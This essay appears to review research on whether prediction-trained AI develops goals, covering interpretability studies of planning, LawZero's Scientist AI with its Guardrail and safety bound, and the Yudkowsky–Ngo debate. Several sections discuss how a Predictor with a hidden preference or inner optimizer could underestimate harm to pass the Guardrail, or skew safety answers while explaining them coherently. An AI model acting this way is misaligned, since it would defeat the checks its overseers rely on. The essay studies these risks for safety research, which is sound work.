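Planning further ahead was much weaker. The researchers gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets. When they suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. The models typically began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break became active, and the model retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line. When the researchers boosted features for particular words in ordinary prose, at most 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and led up to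 it properly.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested rhyming couplets in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, the second line took the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but they tested only five pairs of prompts, and the uncertainty range was 48% to 78%. The replacement had almost no effect in any other model. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line rather than on the state at the line break.

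So size alone does not determine whether a model plans a line. Some models contained the information but did not use it, so probes can easily find signs of planning in a model that does not plan. As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text from a large public collection. These probes did no better at eight tokens ahead than a guess based on word frequency.

These findings fit only part of Arbital's suggestion that consequentialism may be a default outcome of optimizing anything hard enough. Simple planning becomes more common as models grow, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn it separately for each task where it reduces their training error. They found no single planner that a model uses for all tasks. The models in both studies are probably much smaller than those the critics worry about, so this is only weak evidence that larger models lack a general planner.

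### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another approach looks for goals from outside. If a system pursues the wrong goal, its mistakes should lean in one direction. If it has no goal, or cannot hold on to one, its mistakes should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally put the same task to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

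Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Their measure of incoherence is variance as a share of the total error. If a model has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, its incoherence is 60%. A better model might have an error of only 0.04 but a higher incoherence of 75%, because 0.03 of that error is variance.

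Researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

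These are reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. The findings therefore concern premise 4 more than premise 5. They count against a simple version of premise 4, in which rewarding a model for results steadily makes it pursue one goal coherently. They do not rule out a standing preference, because the main tests measure errors against the right answer to a set task. A model could answer physics questions erratically and still consistently favour whatever made people rely on it more. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended goals are hard to study this way, since bias cannot be defined without a known target.

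Inconsistency may also be easy to reduce. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. Averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, because people cannot undo and repeat them, but a developer who wanted a more consistent planner could use it to choose a plan before acting.

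One of their experiments does concern pure predictors. The researchers wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, and recorded its path from many starting positions. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next step as a string of digits, always giving them the correct preceding text. They then let each network continue from its own predictions. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but as size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance, which means the networks learned where the program was heading sooner than they learned to keep to its path.

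This is about the simplest case of imitating a goal. Networks trained only to predict reproduced movement towards a target, and larger networks did so better. But every training example contained the target, which was a point in a mathematical space. The experiment gives no evidence that a network acquired an aim its data did not contain.

Hägele and colleagues also make the general claim that language models before reinforcement learning are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". They argue that systems that optimize some fixed quantity are a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems, so nobody should expect to get one without considerable effort. Rarity alone is not enough to show this. Systems that play strong chess are also a vanishingly small share of all possible systems, and training finds them because something in the training favours them. Critics who make this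 reply still have to explain what in prediction would favour a system that optimizes the world.

### What a decisive test would need

None of these experiments tests for a standing preference in a pure predictor. Leela and the small transformers learned to predict optimizers, and researchers tested them for look-ahead or accurate imitation. The base versions of Qwen-3 were tested only on small grammar problems. Claude and the reasoning models had already had training beyond prediction. There is good evidence that prediction can produce look-ahead and imitated goals, but the arguments for a standing preference still lack both an example and a mechanism.

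A better test would start with a large model trained only on prediction. Its training data should contain as little text as possible from models trained on outcomes, because otherwise any goal it showed might be an imitation of theirs.

The researchers would then need questions for which the accurate answer differs from the answer most likely to bring about a particular outcome. They could ask for the probability that a finished but unpublished drug trial succeeded. They would tell the predictor in one version that a reader will use the answer to decide whether to fund further trials, and in the other that the answer will go into an archive. If the evidence supports 30%, an accurate predictor should give about 30% both times. A predictor that optimizes for more trials might give 60% in the first case and 30% in the second. The trial has to be over because an honest forecast of a future event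 may rightly change when publishing the forecast could affect the event.

A difference between the two answers would not be enough to show that the predictor has a preference of its own, because people who write for investors often exaggerate and a predictor of human text may reproduce the habit. So the researchers would repeat the questions in documents by writers with opposed interests, such as the drug company, a rival and a sceptical regulator. The bias in the answers should change direction with the writer's interests if the predictor is imitating a goal, and keep the same direction if it has a standing preference.

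The researchers would also have to find the cause inside the model. Adapting the method Hanna and Ameisen used for "accountant", they could suppress the features that seem to carry the preference and see whether the answers follow the evidence more closely in every kind of document. To check that the method can detect such a preference, they could train one into a copy of the model by rewarding it for answers that lead to funding. If they found the preference in the copy but not in the original, they would have evidence that the reward made the difference.

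Since simple planning became more common as models grew, the test would need repeating at several sizes. A positive result at any size would show that the preference can emerge spontaneously, but a negative result would leave open whether it appears in models larger than those tested.

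## Training a predictor to have no goals: the Scientist AI proposal

A developer can choose a predictor's data and training rule so that nothing rewards a standing preference. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the research organisation LawZero are taking this approach with the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the idea in 2025. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) gave a non-technical overview in March in *The Scientist AI*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later tried to prove, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that training will rarely produce a dangerous predictor. If the proof's assumptions hold, the critics can't rely on premise 5 for this design.

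### Three pillars of agency

LawZero divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues compare a scale, which can only display a weight, with a language model that can access the internet, send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained to label tumours benign or malignant has no preference between the two classes, but it acquires one if its designers give double weight to mistakes about one class. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

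The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but limits the other two pillars, goals and the ability to act. It has no utility function, and its only action is to report a probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that most loss-of-control risks require all three pillars, so removing one should be enough to prevent them. The Scientist AI's designers limit two as a precaution.

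Limiting the ways the Predictor can act gives little protection by itself, because people act on the probabilities they read, and a text-only oracle with a goal could influence them through its answers. LawZero's better argument is that the Predictor's prior beliefs and data determine one correct probability for each well-posed question, so a perfectly trained Predictor could not alter an answer to promote an outcome it favoured. A real network only approximates the correct probabilities, so a preference could still affect its errors.

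### Recording who said what

Training a predictor on human text causes two problems. The predictor can pick up goals by imitation, and much of the text is false. LawZero proposes to solve both with contextualization, which rewrites each claim in the training data as a record that somebody made it. "X" becomes "source S asserted X", with a date and a place of publication. For example, Bengio and colleagues would replace the false claim "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" with a true record that the Flat Earth Society stated this in its FAQ in 2025.

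The data uses a separate "factual syntax" only for direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements. Everything else, including greetings and opinions, is a communication act. The Predictor also uses factual syntax for hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed. It treats "X is true" as a latent variable, an unobserved fact that might help explain why S asserted X.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compound has a 30% chance of shrinking tumours on the evidence so far. Its maker would announce success 95% of the time if the compound worked and 80% of the time if it did not, so the announcement raises the chance only to about 34%. A report of success from an independent laboratory that reports success for 90% of working compounds and 10% of useless ones would instead raise it to about 79%. The Predictor would learn a lot about the maker's publicity from ten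 thousand copies of its announcement, but almost nothing more about tumours. A language model trained on the raw text might just learn to write such announcements.

Contextualization therefore addresses imitated goals more than standing preferences. The Predictor treats the ambition in a drug company's letter as something to explain, so it is less likely to continue the letter in the company's voice. But it still has to model ambitious people to explain what they write. Bengio and colleagues argue that the rewritten data lose no information, so anyone could in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking the Predictor which word an author would write next. The Predictor can therefore still imitate people, but only if someone asks it to. Fornasiere and colleagues would stop public users from asking by accepting only factual questions and refusing questions about the behaviour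 of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

The method also depends on assumptions that need testing. In most subjects outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly all the records are communication acts, so the Predictor gets little direct practice with factual statements. It could learn to predict who says what without learning to estimate whether the statements are true. To prevent this, the training procedure must always include the truth of X among the possible explanations for someone asserting X. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts about the world will usually explain what people say, because a single fact can account for thousands of statements by different people. They suggest checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases, translations and contradictory pairs. They specify what contextualization must achieve but do not supply a finished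 algorithm.

In LawZero's long-term plan, the Predictor must also start from random parameters, because a network already trained on ordinary text might retain goals it had learned by imitation. As a stopgap, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes fine-tuning an existing language model to estimate the risks of another AI's actions, though this version would have weaker safety guarantees.

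### The Predictor, the Explainer and the Guardrail

The Predictor, written Q, receives a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by updating a broad prior over possible explanations of the world on the whole dataset. The prior favours explanations with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it approximates this target without regard to the answer's effects, so an honest answer can be wrong.

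The Explainer proposes intermediate statements that might help with a question. If the question is whether a compound shrinks tumours, the Explainer might propose z, "the compound binds to the growth protein". The Predictor then judges every part of the argument:

Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) · Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) · Q(y | x, not z)

Suppose the Predictor gives z a 50% chance of being true, and gives the compound a 50% chance of working if z is true and a 10% chance if z is false. Together, these estimates imply a 30% chance that the compound works. If the Predictor's immediate answer was 45%, the two answers are inconsistent, and the training objective penalizes the inconsistency.

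Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator, argue that only the estimator has to be neutral. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. The equation supports their argument when the Predictor is perfectly consistent, because the result is then the same whichever z the Explainer chooses. A misleading Explainer could waste time but could not change the answer. However, a real Predictor is only roughly consistent, so an Explainer that happened to favour questions the Predictor gets wrong could still shift the result.

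Ordinary software, called the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It uses the Guardrail, which is the same Predictor estimating the probability of a harmful event H that the designers have specified. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. The Guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

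The formal rule measures how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, raises the log-odds of harm. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the chance of harm in the toxin case were 1% without the answer, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds from about −4.6 to about −0.8, an increase of 3.8. The scaffold withholds any answer that raises the log-odds by at least a chosen threshold. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, which is not true of every use. For example, a doctor who gets no warning about a drug interaction may harm a patient.

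Small increases can also add up. Suppose 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, well below the threshold. If their effects add, the total increase is 10, which turns a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and assume that the Guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the Predictor matched the ideal posterior. Anyone who deployed the system would have to show that this assumption holds for their particular use.

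The Guardrail is designed to weigh consequences, but people wrote its criterion and can inspect it. However, the Guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates. A Predictor with a hidden preference for some harmful outcome might also underestimate the harm its answers would cause, and so pass the Guardrail's check. The safety case therefore depends on how training shapes the Predictor.

### What consequence invariance forbids

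Consequence invariance requires that training never select a predictor for the downstream effects of its predictions. This requirement covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among saved versions. It forbids reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's approval of an answer changes the network. A company would also violate this requirement if it released three versions of a forecaster and kept the one whose customers made the most money, even if each version had trained only on a fixed dataset.

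The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalize it for misestimating a drug trial's chance of funding, but not for giving an answer that led to the trial losing its funding. Developers may include records of what happened after deployment in a later training run, treating them like any other data. Because a forecast can change the event it predicts, the Predictor also learns to estimate what would happen if it gave a particular number.

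Ordinary training on a fixed body of text already comes close to meeting this requirement. LawZero's proposal differs from current practice mainly in the steps before and after that training. Contextualization changes the data beforehand, and the ban on selection by results rules out most of the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

The formal definition is also meant to specify what having no preference would mean for the Predictor's answers. It uses symmetries of the future, which are ways of swapping possible futures that change neither the past nor the prior probabilities. If such a symmetry swaps two futures, a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them alike.

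In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as that number is between 25% and 75%. Any number in that range is therefore correct once announced, so accuracy doesn't determine which one the Predictor gives. A Predictor that preferred position +5 could steer the counter there by announcing 75% whenever the counter was below +5 and 25% whenever it was above. But left and right are mirror images in this world, so an invariant Predictor that announces 75% at −3 must announce 25% at +3. The steering Predictor would announce 75% at both positions, so it isn't invariant.

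The rule does not prevent every kind of steering. A Predictor that always pulled the counter back towards zero would satisfy it, because zero is its own mirror image. A more important limitation is that real outcomes seldom have exact mirror images. Funding a drug trial and cancelling it, for example, have different causes and different probabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's questions can express them, but do not analyse this. They also say that the formal property would be hard to certify from a system's behaviour. They require it of the training process, and do not expect a half-trained Predictor to satisfy it.

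In realistic cases, then, consequence invariance means in practice that training contains no signal favouring particular outcomes. The predictor could still acquire a preference by accident, and the paper's main theorem concerns how likely that is.

### The safety bound

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit the designers have set, compared with never answering at all. The ideal posterior supplies the probabilities for this test. They then group Predictors into loss bands. Two Predictors are in the same band if they have nearly the same training loss, meaning that they fall short of the ideal posterior by about the same amount. At every step of training,

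P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any loss band among randomly initialized Predictors, before any training. If we drew random networks until one predicted as well as the trained Predictor, the probability that it would be dangerous would be at most R_shell.

C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the fraction of networks that are dangerous within any accuracy band. If one in a trillion random networks in a band is dangerous, and one in a billion trained networks in the same band is, training has multiplied the dangerous fraction by 1,000.

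Suppose R_shell is 10⁻¹². If C_bad is 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most 10⁻⁹. If C_bad is 10¹², the bound is 1, which offers no assurance, since every probability is at most 1.

An example shows how the proof works. Suppose the Predictor has a 90% chance of ending up in a band where the initial dangerous fraction was 10⁻¹², and a 10% chance of ending up in one where it was 10⁻¹³. With C_bad at 1,000, the total risk is at most 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the risk cannot exceed 10⁻⁹ however training distributes the Predictor among the bands.

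The bound avoids the weakness in Hägele and colleagues' argument from rarity because it concerns whether training favours dangerous Predictors over harmless ones that are equally accurate.

However, the theorem assumes that C_bad exists, and it is informative only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell. Critics who accept premise 5 would dispute this, because they believe that training on prediction favours goal-directed networks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem depends on limited enrichment, and they describe the result as "algebraic" once that is granted. They also say that neither term can be computed directly, so the safety case rests on their informal reasons for expecting both to be small.

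#### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 messages for each of them, always in the dangerous direction. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

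They say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure depends almost entirely on independence. A network computes all its answers with the same parameters, so one fault can cause thousands of similar errors. If one Predictor in a million had learned to underrate harms that build up slowly, roughly one in a million would make all 10,000 errors, however small the product of the separate chances. Such a fault need not involve a goal, though a standing preference would also be a single cause of coordinated errors.

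An appendix to the paper offers a more careful version of the argument. In simplified form, it bounds the dangerous fraction in a band by

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − S).

S measures how rare the harmful pattern is among equally accurate Predictors, relative to a neutral reference. K₀ measures how far the random initial networks are already biased towards danger. N is the number of different error patterns that would produce the harm, and K measures how well the training signals happen to single out dangerous networks. If the other terms came to 40, an S of 100 would give a bound of e⁻⁶⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶, while an S of 40 would give no assurance.

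Bengio and colleagues expect S to be large because the Predictor can answer an enormous number of questions, and only a few matter for any one harm. But they note that S could collapse if harmful errors lie along "flat" directions, where a network can change a great deal with almost no effect on its training loss. A preference that leaves ordinary predictions intact would also have almost no effect on the loss. As a partial remedy, they propose giving questions about harm a guaranteed share of the training, so that errors on them affect the loss.

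#### Why training might not favour them

Consequence invariance is the reason to expect a small C_bad. If no training signal refers to the effects of predictions, training can concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if danger happens to be linked to something that training rewards, such as accuracy or consistency.

This is a good argument that training does not directly reward steering the world, but the theory of inner optimizers predicts an accidental link. If training reached networks that run a general search more easily than others with the same loss, and if those networks tended to acquire aims about the world, C_bad could be large without any reward for those aims. There is no good evidence that either condition holds for pure predictors, so the critics have not shown that C_bad is large, though LawZero has not shown that it is small either.

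The paper suggests ways to test both terms. Researchers could train many Predictors from different starting points and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would prove little if the fraction were one in a trillion. Direct sampling would also reveal little about the low-loss bands where training ends, because a random network almost never predicts well. For C_bad, researchers could check whether the signals that guide training also identify networks with some harmless stand-in for danger, such as a deliberately planted preference.

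Readers who reject limited enrichment can use a simpler result. The Predictor becomes safe as computing power grows without limit, if it converges on the ideal posterior and the Guardrail is adequate for that posterior. But this result doesn't guarantee safety at any finite amount of computing power. Its accuracy assumption also allows the Predictor to remain badly wrong on a shrinking share of questions, and those might include the few that matter for a catastrophe.

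#### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem covers only danger that arises from the Predictor's own misalignment. Bengio and colleagues place the following out of scope:

- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power
- deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor
- the question of whether the dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards
- a prior or dataset that someone has engineered to produce harmful answers
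- hostile queries and hidden instructions in text
- agents that people build on top of the Predictor
- several Predictors that interact
- corrections to the accuracy results for finite data and computing power
- a full solution to the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows

The paper reports no experiments. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues said that work on the system was under way and that they were testing each component at increasing scales.

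### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Bengio and colleagues do not claim that an inner optimizer is impossible, but reply that the source of the errors makes no difference to the bound. Errors from an inner optimizer or an ordinary fault must form the same coordinated pattern to cause the harm, so the theorem already covers both. This is logically correct, but any estimate of R_shell and C_bad must then include the chance of an inner optimizer, which is the quantity in dispute.

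*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives more specific reasons to doubt that a hidden agent would appear. One is that an agent needs something persistent to hold its goal, and the Predictor keeps no memory between questions. This would make it harder for a hidden agent to carry out a plan that depended on remembering earlier steps. But the network's parameters do persist, and a preference stored there would not need any memory of earlier answers.

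Another reason is that the prior penalises explanations of the data that contain a hidden agenda. It favours short descriptions, so every extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, and ten bits of "agentic instructions" would reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Time spent scheming would also leave less computing power for accurate predictions. These penalties are large if the agent has to be added from nothing, but smaller if the explanation already includes detailed models of human planners, because the extra bits then need only connect an existing planner to the output. Bengio and colleagues add that the ideal posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one. If the evidence suggested that such an agent was at work, the posterior would assign a higher probability to harm, and the Guardrail would become more cautious.

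A related worry is that the Predictor's answers might not reveal everything it has learned. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. For example, the network might detect a pattern in molecular data which signals that a compound will damage the liver, but answer "probably safe" because most reports describe the compound that way.

Contextualization helps because the user can ask whether the compound is safe rather than what people would say about it. The Explainer also helps because, if it proposes "the compound damages liver cells", the Predictor has to assign that statement a probability consistent with its other answers. A false rationale can therefore make those answers less accurate.

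This works only for knowledge that someone can put into words. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network may contain representations that the Explainer's statements cannot express, and that an inner optimizer could in principle give coherent explanations while shifting answers about safety. Consistency is also a weaker check when nobody ever observes the truth. A trial can eventually show whether a compound damaged livers, but no measurement can establish what an executive intended by withholding a report. For these cases, Bengio and colleagues rely on the bound, arguing that hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only if something uses it to produce a coordinated pattern of errors.

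### Learning causes without acting

Another objection is that the Scientist AI could not become a good scientist. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that nobody can discover what causes what by observation unless they also act or make assumptions about causes. If patients who take a drug live longer, the drug may be helping them, or doctors may be giving it to healthier patients. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations. On this view, LawZero is avoiding the reinforcement learning that lets an AI learn new causal models.

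A commenter on the essay replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people are usually right when they call something a cause. The author answered that an AI which relied on human descriptions would be a "knowledge indexing AI" and not a scientist.

Both sides overlook that the Predictor can learn from experiments it did not perform. When researchers assign a drug by tossing a coin, healthier patients are no more likely to receive it, so anyone who reads the published result can learn about causes from it. Theoretical physicists likewise learn from particle accelerator experiments they did not run. The objection is correct that old experiments will not settle every new question, and Fornasiere and colleagues accept this. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system averages over both and has no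 drive to find out which is right.

People can supply the goals that the Scientist AI lacks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an additional component that proposes experiments for humans to carry out. It scores each experiment by expected information gain, the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. With two equally likely theories, an experiment scores zero if both predict the same result, and one bit if they predict opposite results with certainty, since the result would then settle which theory is right. The component can learn these scores from simulated experiments, in which the Scientist AI supplies the theory and the outcome, so it needs no reward from the real world.

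This is a plausible way to do science without a general-purpose agent, but it brings back some of what the design leaves out, because picking experiments for what they are expected to reveal is consequentialist cognition. The goal is knowledge, but an experiment that tampered with the measuring equipment might also score well. The 2025 paper acknowledges this risk and proposes to exclude experiments that involve such tampering and have the Guardrail reject dangerous or unethical ones. In the later paper, Bengio and colleagues say that any learned component that chooses which tools to use should aim only to make predictions more accurate, and they leave the design of a full agent for future work.

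So the Predictor can remain free of goals while the system around it pursues knowledge. That system might discover cures more slowly than an agent that runs its own laboratory, but this would affect how well it competes with other designs more than how safe it is.

### Where prediction ends and action begins

The proposal also depends on a distinction between agents and non-agents that can look arbitrary. LawZero counts a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and says an ordinary classifier is not. But a developer could train a classifier to label chess moves as good or bad. If someone played whichever move it rated highest, the classifier and the player together would form a chess agent, with no change to the network. Almost any system counts as "merely predicting" under some description, so describing a system that way does not by itself make it safe.

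Unlike a predictor, an agent has a reason to change its answer when people will act on it, as in the proposed test with the unpublished drug trial. People may use a predictor's answer in a plan, but the predictor does not adjust the answer to make the plan succeed.

Training methods also vary by degree. At one extreme, a developer could let a system take many actions every second for several years, show it the results, and reward it based on a company's share price. Training on a fixed dataset is at the other extreme, and reinforcement learning on short tasks is in between. These methods are probably not equally likely to produce an agent that steers the world, since only some of them select for success at steering. Moving towards fixed data should therefore reduce the risk, even if no sharp line separates agents from predictors.

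A critic can accept this and still doubt that the net benefit is large. If agency makes learning more efficient, a developer who avoids it may need a much bigger network and more computing power to reach the same ability, such as finding a treatment for a particular cancer. If larger networks are more likely to develop goals by accident, some of the benefit disappears. How much disappears depends on how much the task gains from consequentialist cognition. For a task that needs little of it, the Predictor would require almost no extra network size or computing power, and the objection would be weak.

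## Whether the most useful tasks need consequentialist cognition

Premise 2 of the critics' case holds that the work which prevents a catastrophe requires consequentialist cognition. If that is true, a predictor without goals would be safe but useless, whether or not optimization ever emerges by itself. However, the premise combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Somebody has to search over outcomes, comparing possible actions by what they would bring about.
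- The AI has to do that search, because people and ordinary software can't.
- The AI has to care about the result, meaning that it keeps steering towards the same outcome when its circumstances or instructions change.

A railway company that needs a bridge must have somebody compare designs, but the engineer it hires to do this need not care whether the railway makes money. If a task only needs somebody to search, people could run the search and have a predictor score each option. If the AI has to do the searching, a pure predictor can't do the task alone, but a planner with no stake in the result still could. Only a task that requires the AI to care about the result requires the kind of agent the critics fear.

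### The argument from the pivotal act

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated these questions in writing with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI safety researcher, and MIRI published the transcript. Yudkowsky asks readers not to present any one of his replies as his central argument, because he chooses arguments to address whatever the other person doubts.

He expected developers to eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Once AGI could be scaled up to dangerous levels, he expected at best three months to two years in which only a few developers had it. After that, too many people would have code that could destroy the world if someone turned up its intelligence. He concluded that one of the first developers would have to use its own AI for a pivotal act. He also thought the act must be beyond unaided humans, because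 otherwise people could perform it now.

Yudkowsky's usual example is building self-replicating nanosystems that melt every GPU, the type of processor that runs most advanced AI. He uses it to indicate how powerful the act would have to be, not as a proposal. He says he has a different act in mind that would be easier to make safe, but he doesn't name it.

His argument then turns to cognition. He thinks problems this hard are searches for an action x that makes

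s(r(x))

high, where r(x) is the result of the action and s scores that result. For the nanosystems, x is a design, r(x) is what the machines would do in the open air, and s measures how well that matches the request. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if such problems turned out not to be searches of this kind.

This formula supports the claim that somebody has to search. If the search is too hard for people, the AI has to do it. But the formula doesn't specify s. The designers could supply a different s for every problem, and the AI could search just as well for each one without caring about any of them.

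Yudkowsky tries to bridge this gap by arguing that nobody could build a system that drives red cars superbly but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. Designers might train it to refuse blue cars, but learning to drive red cars would still give it the ability to drive blue ones. In the same way, an AI that searches well for nanosystem designs would be close to one that searches well for ways to escape control. He accepts that such an AI might never have "driven a blue car", and might never need to. The analogy therefore shows that a powerful planner would be dangerous if something pointed it at the wrong target, but gives no reason to think that anything will.

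### From theorems to alignment research

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, and Yudkowsky said it didn't. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. To find the proof, he would try to build a "shallow" mind that had memorized a huge number of proof patterns through self-play. Human mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and the AI would need some outer program to direct its search. But this program might not need to reflect on itself, so he thought an AI could plausibly be superhuman at formal proofs "but not agentic".

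Ngo and Yudkowsky together identified several reasons why science is harder than theorem proving. A computer can check a formal proof, but people must understand and judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world, which a theorem prover need not model at all. Scientists usually have to think up experiments too, which requires a search over consequences.

| Task | What it adds | Yudkowsky's view in 2021 |
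|---|---|---|
| Proving formal theorems | Search among proofs that a computer can check | Superhuman ability is plausible without agency |
| Analysing data that others collected | A model of the real world | More dangerous than mathematics, perhaps less so than active science |
| Doing active science | A search for informative experiments | Uses planning about real causes and effects |
| Doing alignment research | Writing AI code and modelling human psychology | More dangerous than engineering nanosystems |

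LawZero's Predictor fits the row on analysing data because it learns from experiments that other people performed. Yudkowsky granted that limiting an AI to this kind of analysis would remove an important part of the problem, though training might still produce an active scientist as a simple internal solution. He objected that no pivotal act uses only the ability to analyse data. He said the same about pure mathematics and pure pattern recognition, and added that if someone found a pivotal act in either area, pursuing it would become the obvious line of research.

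In 2021, Yudkowsky thought some superhuman intellectual achievements might not require an agent, but he believed none of those would save the world. This objection does not depend on optimization emerging by itself, but it does depend on a survey of possible pivotal acts, and nobody has published one. Yudkowsky does not disclose his preferred act, so other people can't check whether more limited cognition would be enough for it.

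He separately argued that anyone hoping for a pivotal act made up entirely of predicting text is trying to obtain general abilities by predicting text about "agentic" reasoning, "and that doesn't actually help". This is also Arbital's objection to imitators, and it has the same weakness, because a predictor can model a planner's goals without adopting them.

### Ngo's case for understanding without agency

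Ngo expected AIs could become much better than humans at understanding the world while remaining much less agentic. He used "agency" to mean roughly large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. He therefore thought AIs would be strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower pivotal acts such as alignment research, before they were strongly superhuman at seeking power.

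One of Ngo's reasons was that evolution optimized people very little for science, but a great deal for things like taking over a tribe. An AI as good at science as Einstein should therefore be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Another reason was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do various reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Ngo said he would have been significantly less optimistic if developers had first needed to train language models in complex reinforcement-learning environments.

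He also thought agency consists of separate skills. An AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days might become very good at interpreting the results, yet forget what it was doing if it ran for a month, because nothing in training rewarded long-term memory. It might also lack self-awareness for the same reason.

Yudkowsky replied that limits of this kind may not hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained with an attention window of about 380 tokens, went on to work at about 4,000. Ngo found an increase of one order of magnitude unsurprising, and Yudkowsky said that, having seen one, he would not be surprised by two.

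They also disagreed about whether planning comes in degrees. Ngo thought a system could have a limited ability to reason about its effects on the world. Yudkowsky compared this to asking people in the 16th century to make just one dose of an mRNA vaccine, which is hardly easier than making a hundred million because both require the same industry and science. The comparison is apt if all planning relies on one general mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen found no such mechanism in the relatively small language models they studied.

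Yudkowsky and Ngo both accepted that ignorance could bias their judgment. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what proving theorems has in common with manipulating humans will overestimate how separable the two abilities are. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that any mind that can see can also hear. Without a theory of how the abilities relate, neither bias shows whether an AI could have one without the other.

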